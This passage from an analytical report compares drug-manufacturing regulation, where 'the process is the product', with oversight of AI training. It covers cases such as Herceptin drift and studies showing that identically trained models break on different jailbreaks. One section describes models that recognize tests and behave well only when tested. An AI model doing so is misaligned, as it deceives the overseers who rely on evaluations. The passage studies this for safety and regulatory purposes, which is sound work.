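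The doctrine predicts this kind of accident. A company changed an inactive ingredient for a sensible safety reason, and tests of the hormone gave no warning. No laboratory test available then could reliably predict whether patients would form antibodies, and this is still largely true. Yet good process records were of limited help. The company and its regulators knew exactly what had changed but could not agree on which part of the change mattered, or how much of the problem began after the syringes left the factory.

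### A bigger tank for Myozyme

Patients with Pompe disease, a rare inherited disorder, lack an enzyme that breaks down a stored sugar, so the sugar builds up and damages their muscles. Without treatment, infants with the severe form usually die in their first years. Alglucosidase alfa, which Genzyme sold as Myozyme, replaces the missing enzyme. Sugar chains on the drug carry a tag that lets muscle cells take it up, so these chains affect whether the drug reaches its target.

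In April 2006 FDA approved Myozyme made in 160-liter tanks, which could not produce enough for all the patients who wanted it. Genzyme had already moved to 2,000-liter tanks, and European regulators accepted the enzyme made in them. But in 2008 FDA concluded that the sugars on the two versions differed enough to make them different products, and that Genzyme would need a separate license for the larger scale. This is the expected outcome under the 1996 comparability rules when tests reveal a difference and nobody can show that it is harmless.

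Genzyme supplied some seriously ill American adults with the larger-scale enzyme through a special access program while it sought the license. In May 2010, the FDA approved a large-scale version under a new name, Lumizyme, for patients aged eight and over. The decision relied on a trial in 90 patients with the slower, late-onset form of the disease. After 78 weeks, those receiving the enzyme walked about 28 meters farther in six minutes than those on placebo. Younger patients in the United States stayed on the small-tank version.

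In August 2014, FDA reversed its position after reviewing new information. It decided that Myozyme and Lumizyme were chemically and biochemically comparable and extended Lumizyme's approval to infants. A study of 18 infants who had received enzyme made at the larger scale supported the decision.

The case is often cited as proof that the process is the product, and it does show that growing the same cells in a bigger tank can change the molecule they make. But tests of the enzyme, rather than knowledge of the process, revealed the difference. Nobody has shown that the difference harmed patients. Regulators on two continents reviewed much the same product and disagreed about whether it was still the same medicine. The clearest harm to patients was the delay, which companies can expect when tests can detect a difference but can't establish whether it matters clinically.

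### Trastuzumab without a known change

Roche, which makes Herceptin (trastuzumab), does not appear to have publicly identified a change that caused the drift in the drug's sugars and cell-killing activity described earlier, which makes this case different from the other three. As far as outsiders can tell, an approved process, subject to inspection, began to produce a measurably different antibody.

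The drift also affected two clinical trials of biosimilars. In both, women with early breast cancer received either Herceptin or the biosimilar before surgery, and surgeons then checked whether any tumor remained. In the trial of SB3, now Ontruzant (Pivot et al. 2018), 51.7 percent of the SB3 group had no remaining tumor in the breast, compared with 42.0 percent of the Herceptin group. The trial's design allowed a difference of up to 13 percentage points, but the confidence interval extended to about 17. In the trial of ABP 980, now Kanjinti, the rates were 48 percent for the biosimilar and 41 percent for Herceptin, and the confidence interval again exceeded the margin in the biosimilar's favor.

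Such a result alone could mean that the biosimilar is stronger than it should be, that the original has become weaker, or that chance favored one group. Laboratory measurements of the Herceptin lots made it plausible that the original had become weaker. *Influence of pneumatic transportation on the stability of monoclonal antibodies*, a 2023 paper on how antibodies withstand handling in hospitals, attributes the results to an unexpected change in Herceptin's sugars, which it says could have reduced survival.

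The evidence on survival is weaker. In a later follow-up of part of the SB3 trial, Pivot and colleagues found that the 126 Herceptin patients who had received at least one drifted lot had more recurrences and other setbacks over about three years than the 55 who had received none. Patients were not randomly assigned to lots, and with only 181 of them, a few recurrences could change the result substantially. Trastuzumab also works in other ways that did not change, such as blocking growth signals from HER2. The drifted lots may have been less effective, and there is a known mechanism for this, but the size of any loss is uncertain.

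*Drifts in N-Linked Glycosylation Result in ADCC Potency Variation of Perjeta®* (2022) reports a shift similar to trastuzumab's in the sugars and cell-killing strength of pertuzumab, another Roche antibody against HER2, in lots from August 2020 to October 2021 in China.

The drift counts against the doctrine's claim that a controlled process keeps later lots like those in the trials. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* concludes that if the original has changed, its past results are less useful as a fixed standard of comparison in biosimilar trials. A rule requiring the company only to keep to its approved process would not have helped, but it might have helped to require the company to compare the fucose-free share of every lot with that of the trial lots.

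### Hundreds of changes with no known effect

These cases are well known because they are unusual. *Clinical and regulatory perspectives on biosimilar therapies and intended copies of biologics* (Mysler, Pineda and colleagues, 2016) lists ordinary reasons for changing a process, such as making a product more stable, producing more of it or meeting a new regulatory requirement. A manufacturer will have many such reasons over the decades it sells a successful antibody.

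European regulators publish an assessment report for each medicine and list later changes to it, so the changes can be counted. In *Authorized manufacturing changes for therapeutic monoclonal antibodies (mAbs) in European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) documents*, Vezér and colleagues (2016) counted 404 manufacturing changes across 29 antibodies, an average of about 14 each, and rated 22 as high risk, 286 as moderate and 96 as low. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* (2021) reports that many changes to Remicade and Humira, two heavily used antibodies for inflammatory disease, did not alter product quality. These changes included moves to new sites and larger tanks.

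The survey counted approvals, so it did not measure how the changes affected patients. Even if none of the 404 changes harmed anyone, the true rate of harmful changes could still be as high as about 0.7 percent, or roughly one in 135, at 95 percent confidence. That risk would be tolerable for a single change but less so for a product that goes through 14. This bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm.

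The list also has a gap like the one in Cutter's records, because it contains only changes that regulators approved. If a company tried a new cell line, found that the product no longer matched and gave up, as Biogen did with its first replacement line for Avonex, the attempt would not appear. The low rate of known problems therefore applies only to changes that had already passed a comparability exercise. It suggests that the present system of testing and review works fairly well, but it is little evidence of what would happen without that system. Drifts are also missing, because they are unintended and companies don't apply for approval to make them.

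For *Acceptable changes in quality attributes of glycosylated biopharmaceuticals* (2011), Schiestl and colleagues bought and tested lots of three biologics over several years: Aranesp, a longer-acting relative of epoetin; rituximab, an antibody used against lymphoma and rheumatoid arthritis; and Enbrel, an arthritis drug. All three had changed. In some rituximab lots, the share of sugar chains without fucose had risen several-fold, and the antibody's cell-killing activity had also increased. In Enbrel, one common sugar form had dropped from about half of the chains to about 30 percent. Most of the changes were abrupt, as one would expect if the companies had changed their processes.

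Because old and new versions had been on the market at the same time with the same label, Schiestl and colleagues concluded that regulators must have known of the changes and found them acceptable. Schiestl's team worked for Sandoz, a biosimilar maker, which benefits if regulators accept that original products vary too. That interest doesn't affect the measurements, and *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* similarly describes the shifts in rituximab and Enbrel as having had no clinical impact.

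"No known impact" would be a safer description of the rituximab shift. Rituximab's cell-killing activity rose by about as much as trastuzumab's fell, and no one ran a trial comparing the old rituximab lots with the new. Reviewers consider the shift harmless because regulators accepted it and no reports of problems followed. For trastuzumab, two trials that could detect a small difference happened to be running.

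### The harms that doctors can notice

One well-traced case report is good evidence that a mechanism exists. After Cutter, nobody could reasonably doubt that debris in a vaccine might protect live virus, and after Eprex, companies had reason to examine stoppers and syringes as well as proteins. But even many case reports can't establish how often a mechanism operates, because changes that go well don't get written up. Accounts of AI updates that went wrong have the same limitation.

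The cases also over-represent harms that are easy to recognize. Polio is uncommon in April, and paralysis that starts in the injected arm is rarer still. Antibodies against erythropoietin were so rare before 1998 that a handful of cases in one country stood out. Investigators could also trace each patient to a brand and often to a lot number.

Even so, they needed very large numbers of patients. The problem with Cutter's vaccine became apparent in about two weeks because some 400,000 people had received it in that time. At Eprex's rate of 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, a trial would need to follow nearly 17,000 patients for a year to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Distinguishing a pattern from chance would take several cases. Doctors recognized the problem with Eprex only after patients had been taking the new formulation for years.

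Breast cancer often returns even after the best treatment, so an oncologist whose patient relapsed on a weaker lot of trastuzumab would have had no reason to suspect the lot. If some relapses resulted from the drift, nobody can now identify them. The drift became known only through competitors' laboratory measurements.

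## The argument for applying the doctrine to AI models, and the conditions it needs

The doctrine rests on an inference from the lots that patients have already received to later lots from the same process. The inference holds only under four conditions:

- Clinical trials or long use connect what the process makes to what happens to patients.
- Repeating the process gives nearly the same product.
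- The manufacturer knows which steps matter and controls them.
- Someone notices changes, whether intended or not, and compares the product before and after.

The manufacturing failures described above violated different conditions. Cutter's vaccine did not meet the first condition, because it was not in the trial, or the third, because nobody realized how much filtration mattered. Eprex did not meet the fourth, because no laboratory comparison could predict the antibodies. When Herceptin drifted, it no longer met the second condition, and it did not meet the fourth until competitors measured the lots.

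*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a more general form of this inference, in which a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs without using a detector. This works because chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a ton of fuel can give off. An inspector reading a company's training records would need a comparable rule, even a loose one, that connects what went into a model with what the model does.

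### Why training looks like the place to inspect

The best case for applying the doctrine to AI starts from how little the tests can cover. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that the outputs a regulator would worry about can be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. Testers also tend to look for problems they have already imagined. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior. It compares red-teaming to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

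Some test results also can't be interpreted without information about training. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Carpenter and Ezell list this contamination among the reasons that tests mislead. An outside tester who sees only the model's answers can't easily rule it out, but someone with access to the training data can search it for the questions, even if it runs to trillions of tokens. Training records are therefore useful for judging tests, even if nobody can predict a model's behavior from them.

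Regulators have another reason to look at training, apart from the doctrine. There is little risk that anyone will take and use a drug that fails in development. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unreleased model is different, because its weights can be stolen. A developer can also use a model internally for months before releasing it. A regulator that acts only when a company wants to sell a model would be too late in both cases.

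The argument is that tests miss most of a model's behavior but training produced all of it, so overseeing training means overseeing the source of the untested behavior. But knowing a cause doesn't always make its effects predictable. Next month's weather results from today's, yet forecasters can't say which days it will rain. Coglianese and Crum write that adjustments during training can produce "wild fluctuations in model outcomes", and that details such as how a developer shuffles the data may matter too. If so, training decisions are important, but an inspector who knows the training process only approximately may learn little from it about the model.

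### Copies, reruns and versions

In medicine, "the same product" usually means that one lot is like another. For AI, it could mean that two copies of a model are alike, that two training runs with the same recipe give similar models, or that a new version resembles the one before it. Process control serves a different purpose in each case.

The doctrine arose to extend trial results to lots that no trial had used. AI models do not need it for that purpose because their weights copy exactly. Copies therefore need no process control, however carelessly the developer trained the original.

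A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same prompt. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that when the same models were given the same prompts repeatedly and always chose the most probable next token, only 12 to 58 percent of responses matched exactly from one run to the next. Computers process prompts in batches, and the makeup of a batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. Occasionally this changes one token, and the rest of the answer then diverges. The effect on the safety results was small. Between 1.0 and 4.3 percent of the verdicts on whether a model had refused a request changed, and changes in each direction nearly canceled out.

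The additions that companies make to the weights are a bigger complication. A customer may train a model further on its own data or connect it to software that lets it act, and Carpenter and Ezell note that either can change the model's risks. Test results for the original weights then apply only partly to the service people use.

Reruns also matter because they are the direct way to find out how much the recipe determines. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that it takes two runs of one data recipe to separate the effect of the run from the effect of the recipe. But a developer that is satisfied with a model has little reason to pay for a second run, so customers will rarely see two models from one recipe. If two runs of the same recipe produced models that differed in some dangerous behavior nobody had tested, an auditor who approved the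 recipe would have approved both models without knowing which one the company was selling.

Researchers can overlook this too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially ranked recipes by a single score each, which assumes that a recipe would get the same score twice. Its own repeat of the fine-tuning with new seeds showed that the assumption was false.

AI developers intend new versions of a model to differ from old ones. They double the training data, for example, to get a model that can do things the last one could not, whereas a drug company that installs a larger tank wants the same antibody out of it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on a workshop whose participants kept comparing AI to drugs, draws a different contrast, warning that drugs typically have stable, well-defined compositions whereas AI systems change with updates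 and context. This contrast is less useful because it overstates the stability of biologics, whose manufacturers often change the process.

Nearly every new model would therefore fail a comparability exercise modeled on Q5E, because the standard is "highly similar" and the developer wants the new model to be different. A more workable version would separate the properties the developer means to change from those it means to keep. Programming skill might be allowed to rise without limit, while the rate at which the model helps with dangerous requests would have to stay within limits agreed in advance. This could work for behavior that someone has thought to list, but it could miss interactions between the two kinds of property. For example, a model that is better at chemistry may give more dangerous answers even if it refuses as often as before.

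Evidence from use also doesn't accumulate the way it does for a drug. Carpenter and Ezell observe that FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took much the same molecule. If a model causes harm in March and the developer replaces it in April, it's unclear how far the March report applies to the new model. Years of safe use would therefore count for less than they do for a drug, where they partly make up for the small size of clinical trials.

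### The nearest counterpart in medicine

The table shows how an antibody, a therapy made from a patient's own cells, and a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) compare on the four conditions.

| Condition | Antibody | Therapy from the patient's own cells | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials or long use connect the process to outcomes | Strong: trials in hundreds of patients, then years of use | Moderate: small trials in which every patient receives a different lot | Weak: wide use of earlier versions, but rarely a trial with agreed outcomes |
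| Repeating the process gives nearly the same product | Good: lots mostly stay within limits, with occasional drifts | Partial: patients' cells differ, so the company may adapt its steps | Exact for copies, uncertain for reruns |
| The maker knows and controls the steps that matter | Good for attributes that scientists understand | Partial: the company may not know what makes the cells effective | Mixed: a developer can record every step but often can't say which ones shape a behavior |
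| Someone notices changes and compares | Good for planned changes, poor for slow drift | Difficult: little material and weak tests | Mixed: the developer knows what it changed but compares only the behavior it tests |

Cell therapy looks like the closest match to AI models. No lot is repeated, so a trial of a cell therapy is really a trial of the process, and FDA still licenses these products. Supporters of process-based oversight can fairly say that medicine already has a working system for approving one-of-a-kind products.

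That precedent depends on having made many lots. *Manufacturing human mesenchymal stem cells at clinical scale* (Jossen, van den Bos and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of producing stem cell therapies. Companies that use patients' own cells make many small batches, each with one or a few doses for one person. Companies that use a donor's cells can treat many patients from one large batch, and the paper reports that a 50-liter tank has produced enough cells for up to 177 doses. A frontier model combines the two, because the developer makes it once, as with a patient's own cells, and supplies every user from that one batch, as with a donor's.

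The doctrine is harder to apply to frontier AI models than to cell therapies made from a patient's own cells, because there are fewer products to judge the process by and each failure can harm more people. If a company has treated 300 patients with their own cells and 3 of the 300 lots failed, the true failure rate is between about 0.2 and 2.9 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is useful for the next patient to know. A developer that has trained five frontier models with no serious failure can rule out only failure rates above 45 percent, and even that calculation treats five different recipes as one process. A bad model also reaches all its users, whereas a bad lot of cells harms one patient.

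Regulators also rely on the process in cell therapy for reasons that don't apply to AI. The cells may survive only a few days, and every cell used for testing is one the patient won't receive. A model doesn't spoil, and testing doesn't use it up, so a regulator unsure about a model can ask for another month of tests.

A frontier model is unique, like a cell therapy, but it lacks the long run of earlier lots that makes a cell therapy's process worth trusting. Cell banks suggest a partial solution. Manufacturers of donor-derived cells make many batches from a master cell bank, a frozen stock of cells, much as a developer post-trains one base model into several products. Evidence about the base model might carry over to those products better than it carries over from one generation to the next, provided that post-training doesn't change the relevant behavior, and researchers can measure whether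 it does.

### A product that may respond to the test

Training could produce a model that behaves well only under test. Suppose a developer rewards a model for refusing dangerous requests. If all the training examples look like exercises, a model that refuses only when a request looks like an exercise earns the same rewards as one that always refuses, so the rewards can't steer training toward either one. Carpenter and Ezell raised this possibility in 2024, and the expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio has since confirmed that some models can recognize a test.

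If a model responds differently to test prompts than to real ones, the problem is worse than having too few tests. Even 10 million clean results would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested, without putting an upper limit on its failure rate in real use.

Supporters of process-based oversight can reply that this makes training records more valuable. However a model behaves during tests, it can't alter a log of which examples the developer rewarded, as long as the developer keeps the log out of its reach. The log might show that the developer trained the model on prompts resembling the official tests, or penalized it for mentioning that it was being tested, which could teach it to stop saying so. Developers can also save copies of the model during training and test the early ones, which may be less able to recognize a test.

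The reply is a good reason to doubt the tests, but it doesn't make the training records any more predictive. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when tested could have very similar records. To learn which training processes produce deceptive models, researchers would have to compare many models and know which were deceptive. That requires a measurement the models can't fake. Medicine has one because patients recover or relapse regardless of the assay result. The nearest equivalents for AI are records of a model's behavior in real use and methods that examine its internal workings directly. Carpenter and Ezell treat the latter as a promising complement to behavioral tests, but in 2024 they considered it an open question whether such methods would give useful insight into large models.

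The objection is therefore a reason to trust tests less, but it doesn't provide another way to establish what they miss. Inspecting training is still worthwhile because it can catch specific bad practices, such as training on the test, but it can't certify that a model with clean records will behave the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Approving models, watching training or regulating companies

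Writers who compare AI regulation to FDA disagree partly because they have different parts of FDA's work in mind. Carpenter and Ezell mean approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and the regulator can block it based on the results. They argue that this works for drugs because regulators can identify the product and the company, can see that development and testing are taking place, and know most of the harms to look for. For example, doctors have decades of data on how often drugs cause liver damage and what happens to the patients.

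Frontier AI falls short on each point to some degree. A company can modify a model after approval, and it's unclear how large a change would make it a new product. Some harms have unknown probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Government oversight is also limited. Carpenter and Ezell contrast it with banking, where US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. They add that enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

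Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI, since FDA took most of a century to develop its own methods. Much of their criticism concerns tests of the finished product, so it does not directly undermine oversight of training. But inspectors would also need to know that a training run was taking place. The scale of frontier training may help, because large runs need so much computing power that data center operators could notice them.

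The AI Now Institute, a research organization, convened experts on FDA and AI, who did not always agree. In the memo that followed, the institute argues that FDA's approach fits most comfortably at the level of the application, where a product has a definite use and someone can check whether it works. For example, a trial can compare the diagnoses of a tool that reads chest X-rays with what turned out to be wrong with the patients. For the underlying base model, the institute describes "potentially intractable challenges", chiefly that nobody can list all possible harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks across a whole system, may be a better guide there.

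This fits the condition that outcomes must be linked to the process, because an application has users and results that a trial can measure. AI Now also asks, at a minimum, for documentation of base models and the data behind them, so that others can evaluate the applications. These records would only support tests, so nobody would have to predict a model's behavior from how it was made. A focus on applications leaves out harms that arise before there is an application, such as theft of the weights, and harms from a general chatbot whose uses nobody has specified.

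Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) goes furthest toward overseeing training itself. Its proposal borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs, with some elements from FDA, and would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before training, the developer would submit the model's design and data, a schedule, its safety and security measures, and a forecast of the model's capabilities at several points during the run, with a tolerance range for each. Inspectors would compare the results at each point with the forecast.

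If a result fell outside its range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts. If the model was turning out much more capable than expected, the regulator could demand stronger security or pause the run. Salvador's extreme case is a model that matches the best in the world with only a third of its training complete. Meanwhile, the regulator and developer would agree on the requirements for release and the tests for each. The developer would run those tests after training, and the regulator would decide whether to allow the release.

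The scheme has an advantage over simply licensing a recipe because developers predict the product from the process, and their predictions are checked while there is still time to stop. A developer that keeps missing its own forecasts has shown that it doesn't understand its process. The checks resemble the "tests in process" that the government adopted after the Cutter disaster.

The forecasts would cover capability, though, and a developer might accurately predict a model's exam scores without knowing whether it would deceive its users. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the available forecasting methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly. A fixed computing threshold would also miss more of the capable models over time, because developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing power as methods improve. The report notes that a model with 7 billion weights outperformed,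 on a standard exam, the best model of two years earlier, which had 280 billion.

Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* makes a separate argument for regulating inputs, with rules aimed at the companies that build models and at who controls the data, computing power and models. Leicht gives four reasons. Product rules count harms without weighing benefits, although a model's ability to teach can help both a child and a criminal. Autonomous AI agents make it hard to trace an outcome back to a user or developer. Some of the largest effects, such as those people attribute to smartphones, come from widespread use rather than from any single product. Product rules also miss models that a company uses only internally.

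Leicht reaches a similar recommendation, but the argument conflicts with the biologics doctrine. The doctrine needs a strong link between how a company makes a product and what the product does. Leicht wants to regulate companies partly because that link is weak, with outcomes "often inscrutable" and far removed from development decisions. If Leicht is right, there may be good reasons to hold developers responsible for being careful and open, but a regulator could not learn which models are safe by auditing their training. Leicht also accepts that regulating companies in this way would allow some preventable harms in the near term.

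Management-based regulation depends less on prediction than the doctrine does, and it requires more of firms than openness. It requires a firm to analyze its own risks, plan how to control them and, usually, follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish it from rules that prescribe what firms must do and from rules that set limits on results. They recommend it where regulators can't easily measure results and where firms differ or their technology keeps changing.

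Food safety is their clearest example. Inspectors can't test every piece of meat, and some meat has to ship before the laboratory results come back. American rules therefore require a processor to find the points in production where contamination could enter or be stopped, and to set a limit at each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. The processor must also record what it does when a limit isn't met. The government still tests samples for bacteria, so these controls supplement testing.

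Whether AI fits depends partly on how alike the developers are. *Certified Safe* describes a standard development sequence across the leading companies, which would favor prescribing steps. Coglianese and Crum, who apply the management-based approach to AI, emphasize variety in the models and their uses. Coglianese and Lazer's criterion also requires stability over time. AI training methods change quickly enough that a prescribed step might be obsolete within a year or two, so on that point the case for management-based rules seems stronger. Coglianese and Crum would have firms document a system's purpose and likely failures, try to break it during training, and open their records to regulators or outside auditors.

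They cite evidence that the approach has reduced harm elsewhere, including lower toxic air pollution in states that required prevention plans and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules. In both fields, however, researchers could measure the results afterwards to see whether the plans worked. Coglianese and Lazer warn that "good management" is often ambiguous, that firms may write plans to minimize their own costs, and that inspectors may lack the expertise to judge those plans. A 2002 US government audit found that meat inspectors often did not know enough about bacterial contamination to evaluate the plans.

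An AI regulator would face the same difficulty with less information about harm. Coglianese and Crum propose a mandatory, central system for reporting incidents, partly inspired by the confidential reports that aviation regulators collect. Regulators could learn about training from such reports only if each one identified the exact version of the model involved, as lot numbers did for vaccine after the Cutter disaster.

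## Experiments that repeat the same AI training

Researchers can test whether a training recipe gives nearly the same AI model each time by running it more than once and comparing the models. Few studies have done this, and the main results come from models with 1 billion parameters (weights) or fewer, much smaller than the ones companies sell.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 paper by Chi-Wei Chang and three colleagues, reports the most direct test. Safety testers usually try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, on one finished model and attribute the failures they find to its data and safety training. Chang's team asked whether a second model with the same data and safety training would fail on the same prompts.

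### One recipe, trained three times

Chang's team started with 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection. These 1-billion-parameter models had been trained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the text. The team put each base model through the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models.

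Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a separate model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt was the share of its 20 answers that were not refusals. The researchers then measured the correlation between two models' failure rates across the prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would show a correlation below 1, and the researchers corrected for this.

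| What two models have in common | Correlation of failure rates across prompts | Chance that a prompt that nearly always breaks one also nearly always breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with a new post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data recipe, with a new pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Retraining the base model lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 recipes.

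Models trained on different data had a correlation almost as high as 0.811, because all the models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply under the strongest attacks. For a subset of 1,212 prompts, the researchers could estimate and subtract the effects of how strong each attack was and how hard each request was to refuse. The gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from separate runs of the same recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Knowing the data recipe therefore adds little to what a tester could guess about any model of this kind.

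From a model's failure rates, the researchers could always identify which of 75 pretraining runs had produced it. The same method identified the right data recipe for 24 of 50 models, where guessing would have found two. Failure rates therefore also carry information about a model's recipe, though much less than about its pretraining run.

A safety test of a model from one training run still has some value for a model from another. Chang's team took the 10 percent of prompts that worked best against one model and tried them on a model from a different run of the same recipe. The second model failed on them only about 7 percent less often. The ranking of attacks carried over less well. The most effective of 91 attack methods stayed the most effective in only 27 percent of pairs of models from different runs, compared with 67 percent of pairs from the same run.

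These figures depend on the model that did the labeling, which often labeled refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53 percent, which the researchers corrected to 28 percent. If it mislabeled similar answers in the same way, models from one run would look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each. The gap between same-run and same-recipe pairs was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the labeling model's, so the mistakes might explain part of the gap but not all. The gap also stayed about the same when the team replaced the safety data used in post-training.

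The main limitation is model size. The gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes so close together give little basis for predicting what happens in a model hundreds of times larger. The 25 recipes also differed only in their pretraining data. All of them included the same kind of safety training, and a developer that skipped it would certainly get a different model. The experiment shows that the choice of pretraining text does little to predict where safety training will fail, which is a narrower finding than that the recipe doesn't matter.

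### How often a model fails

The data recipe mattered more for how often a model failed overall. Chang and colleagues averaged each of the 150 models' failure rates over all the jailbreaks. The recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance among models, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. With only 25 recipes, these shares are uncertain, and the recipe's could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 70 percent.

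Someone with a developer's records could therefore predict how often its models will fail better than which requests will make them fail. A comparable biologics factory would produce lots with about the same amount of impurity, but a different impurity each time. A release specification that limited only the total amount would pass every lot, but it would protect patients only if all the possible impurities were about equally harmful. AI failures are not equally harmful. A model that reveals how to pick a lock could have the same failure rate as one that helps with a biological weapon.

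Even the overall failure rate of a single model is a poor estimate of its recipe's average. The recipes' average failure rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and a single model's rate typically differed from its own recipe's average by 3.4 points. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23 percent of the time. Averaging three base models per recipe would cut the typical error to about 2 points.

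Scores on ordinary tests of ability vary less between repeated trainings. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The models averaged 70.1 percent on a 10,000-question test of everyday common sense, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On a test of trivia knowledge, they averaged 42.7 percent, with a standard deviation of about half a point.

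For most of the 13 tests, the choice of seed moved the score by less than the choice of questions would have. The exceptions included a set of hard reasoning problems, where two standard deviations across seeds came to 1.7 points and the margin of error from the choice of questions was only 1.1.

*PolyPythias* (2025) also reports that training was highly consistent across random seeds, apart from a few outliers. The study used ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

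These results are encouraging for a regulator who wants to forecast a model's general ability from its recipe, as *Certified Safe* proposes. They are less useful for judging safety, because neither project trained its models to refuse anything. Average scores can also hide differences between models, since two models that each answer 70 percent of the questions correctly can disagree on up to 60 percent of the test.

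### Variation from the later stages of training

Post-training is also random, and several studies have found that the variation between runs can be as large as the effects researchers were trying to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) took two small models that already refused many harmful requests and trained them further on ordinary questions and answers, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter model fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another.

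In every case, though, the extra training made the model substantially more harmful. Anyone who knew the process could have predicted the direction of the change but not its exact size. A developer that ran the training once and measured 73 percent could not have known that another run might give 82 percent.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes training larger models to reason in Greek. The researchers spent several weeks trying to improve the models' test scores with better data, and they built five more training sets before retraining one configuration with new seeds. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. This 7.7-point range was bigger than the largest effect they had measured from any change to the data or recipe, which was 6.3 points. They calculated that they would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe to detect a 6.3-point effect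 reliably, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect.

The low-scoring run also skipped the requested answer format 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the other two. But all three models learned to reason in Greek, the goal of the training. This looks like a common pattern, where a process reliably produces the behavior it directly rewards or demonstrates but varies more in its side effects.

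*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports a similar problem in reinforcement learning. Mendi and Bent trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One version of the reward counted only correct decisions. The other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning, so that a person could learn something by reading it. They trained each version with three seeds and measured how much the model's decisions depended on the content of its reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the plain reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the bonus. The average is higher with the bonus, but the difference is smaller than the spread among the plain-reward runs, and three runs per version can't settle whether the bonus increased the dependence. Each run was statistically significant on its own, but a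 significance test on one model's answers doesn't account for variation between training runs.

Seeds don't always have such large effects. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of training models to operate software, varied the seed and the batch of training examples separately. The seed explained at most 10 percent of the variance in any of three settings, but a fresh batch of examples from the same source could matter a good deal. In one hard setting, the average score was 0.53 with one draw of the data and 0.29 with others. When the researchers took all their samples from a single batch, the spread fell by half and none of 24 runs failed badly, compared with three of 10 with independent batches.

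If a training recipe says to collect 10,000 examples in a certain way, two developers who follow it faithfully will collect different examples. This affects what a regulator would count as the same process. An auditor would need more than a record of the method to know what the model learned from.

### Why the same seed gives a different model

Reusing the seed removed only a little of this variation in one experiment. Chang and colleagues trained one base model twice more from its original seed, using the same text in the same order, and confirmed that the starting weights were identical. After post-training, the models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 with one another. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run.

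It did not help on harmless prompts, where one rerun matched the original less closely than runs with different seeds matched each other. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the text, made no detectable difference either.

The reason is rounding, which also makes a finished model's answers vary slightly. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

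Training a model involves enormous numbers of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that computes them, splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes and then combines the partial results. In some operations, the order in which it combines them depends on which lanes finish first, so the order can change between runs on the same machine.

Chang and colleagues traced how two runs with the same seed diverged. After a single training step, nearly all the blocks of weights already differed by a few parts in a million. After 100 steps the difference was about 2 percent. Each step starts from the weights that the previous one left, so the differences accumulated. By the final step (69,369), the repeated run was about 94 percent as far from the original as a run with a different seed.

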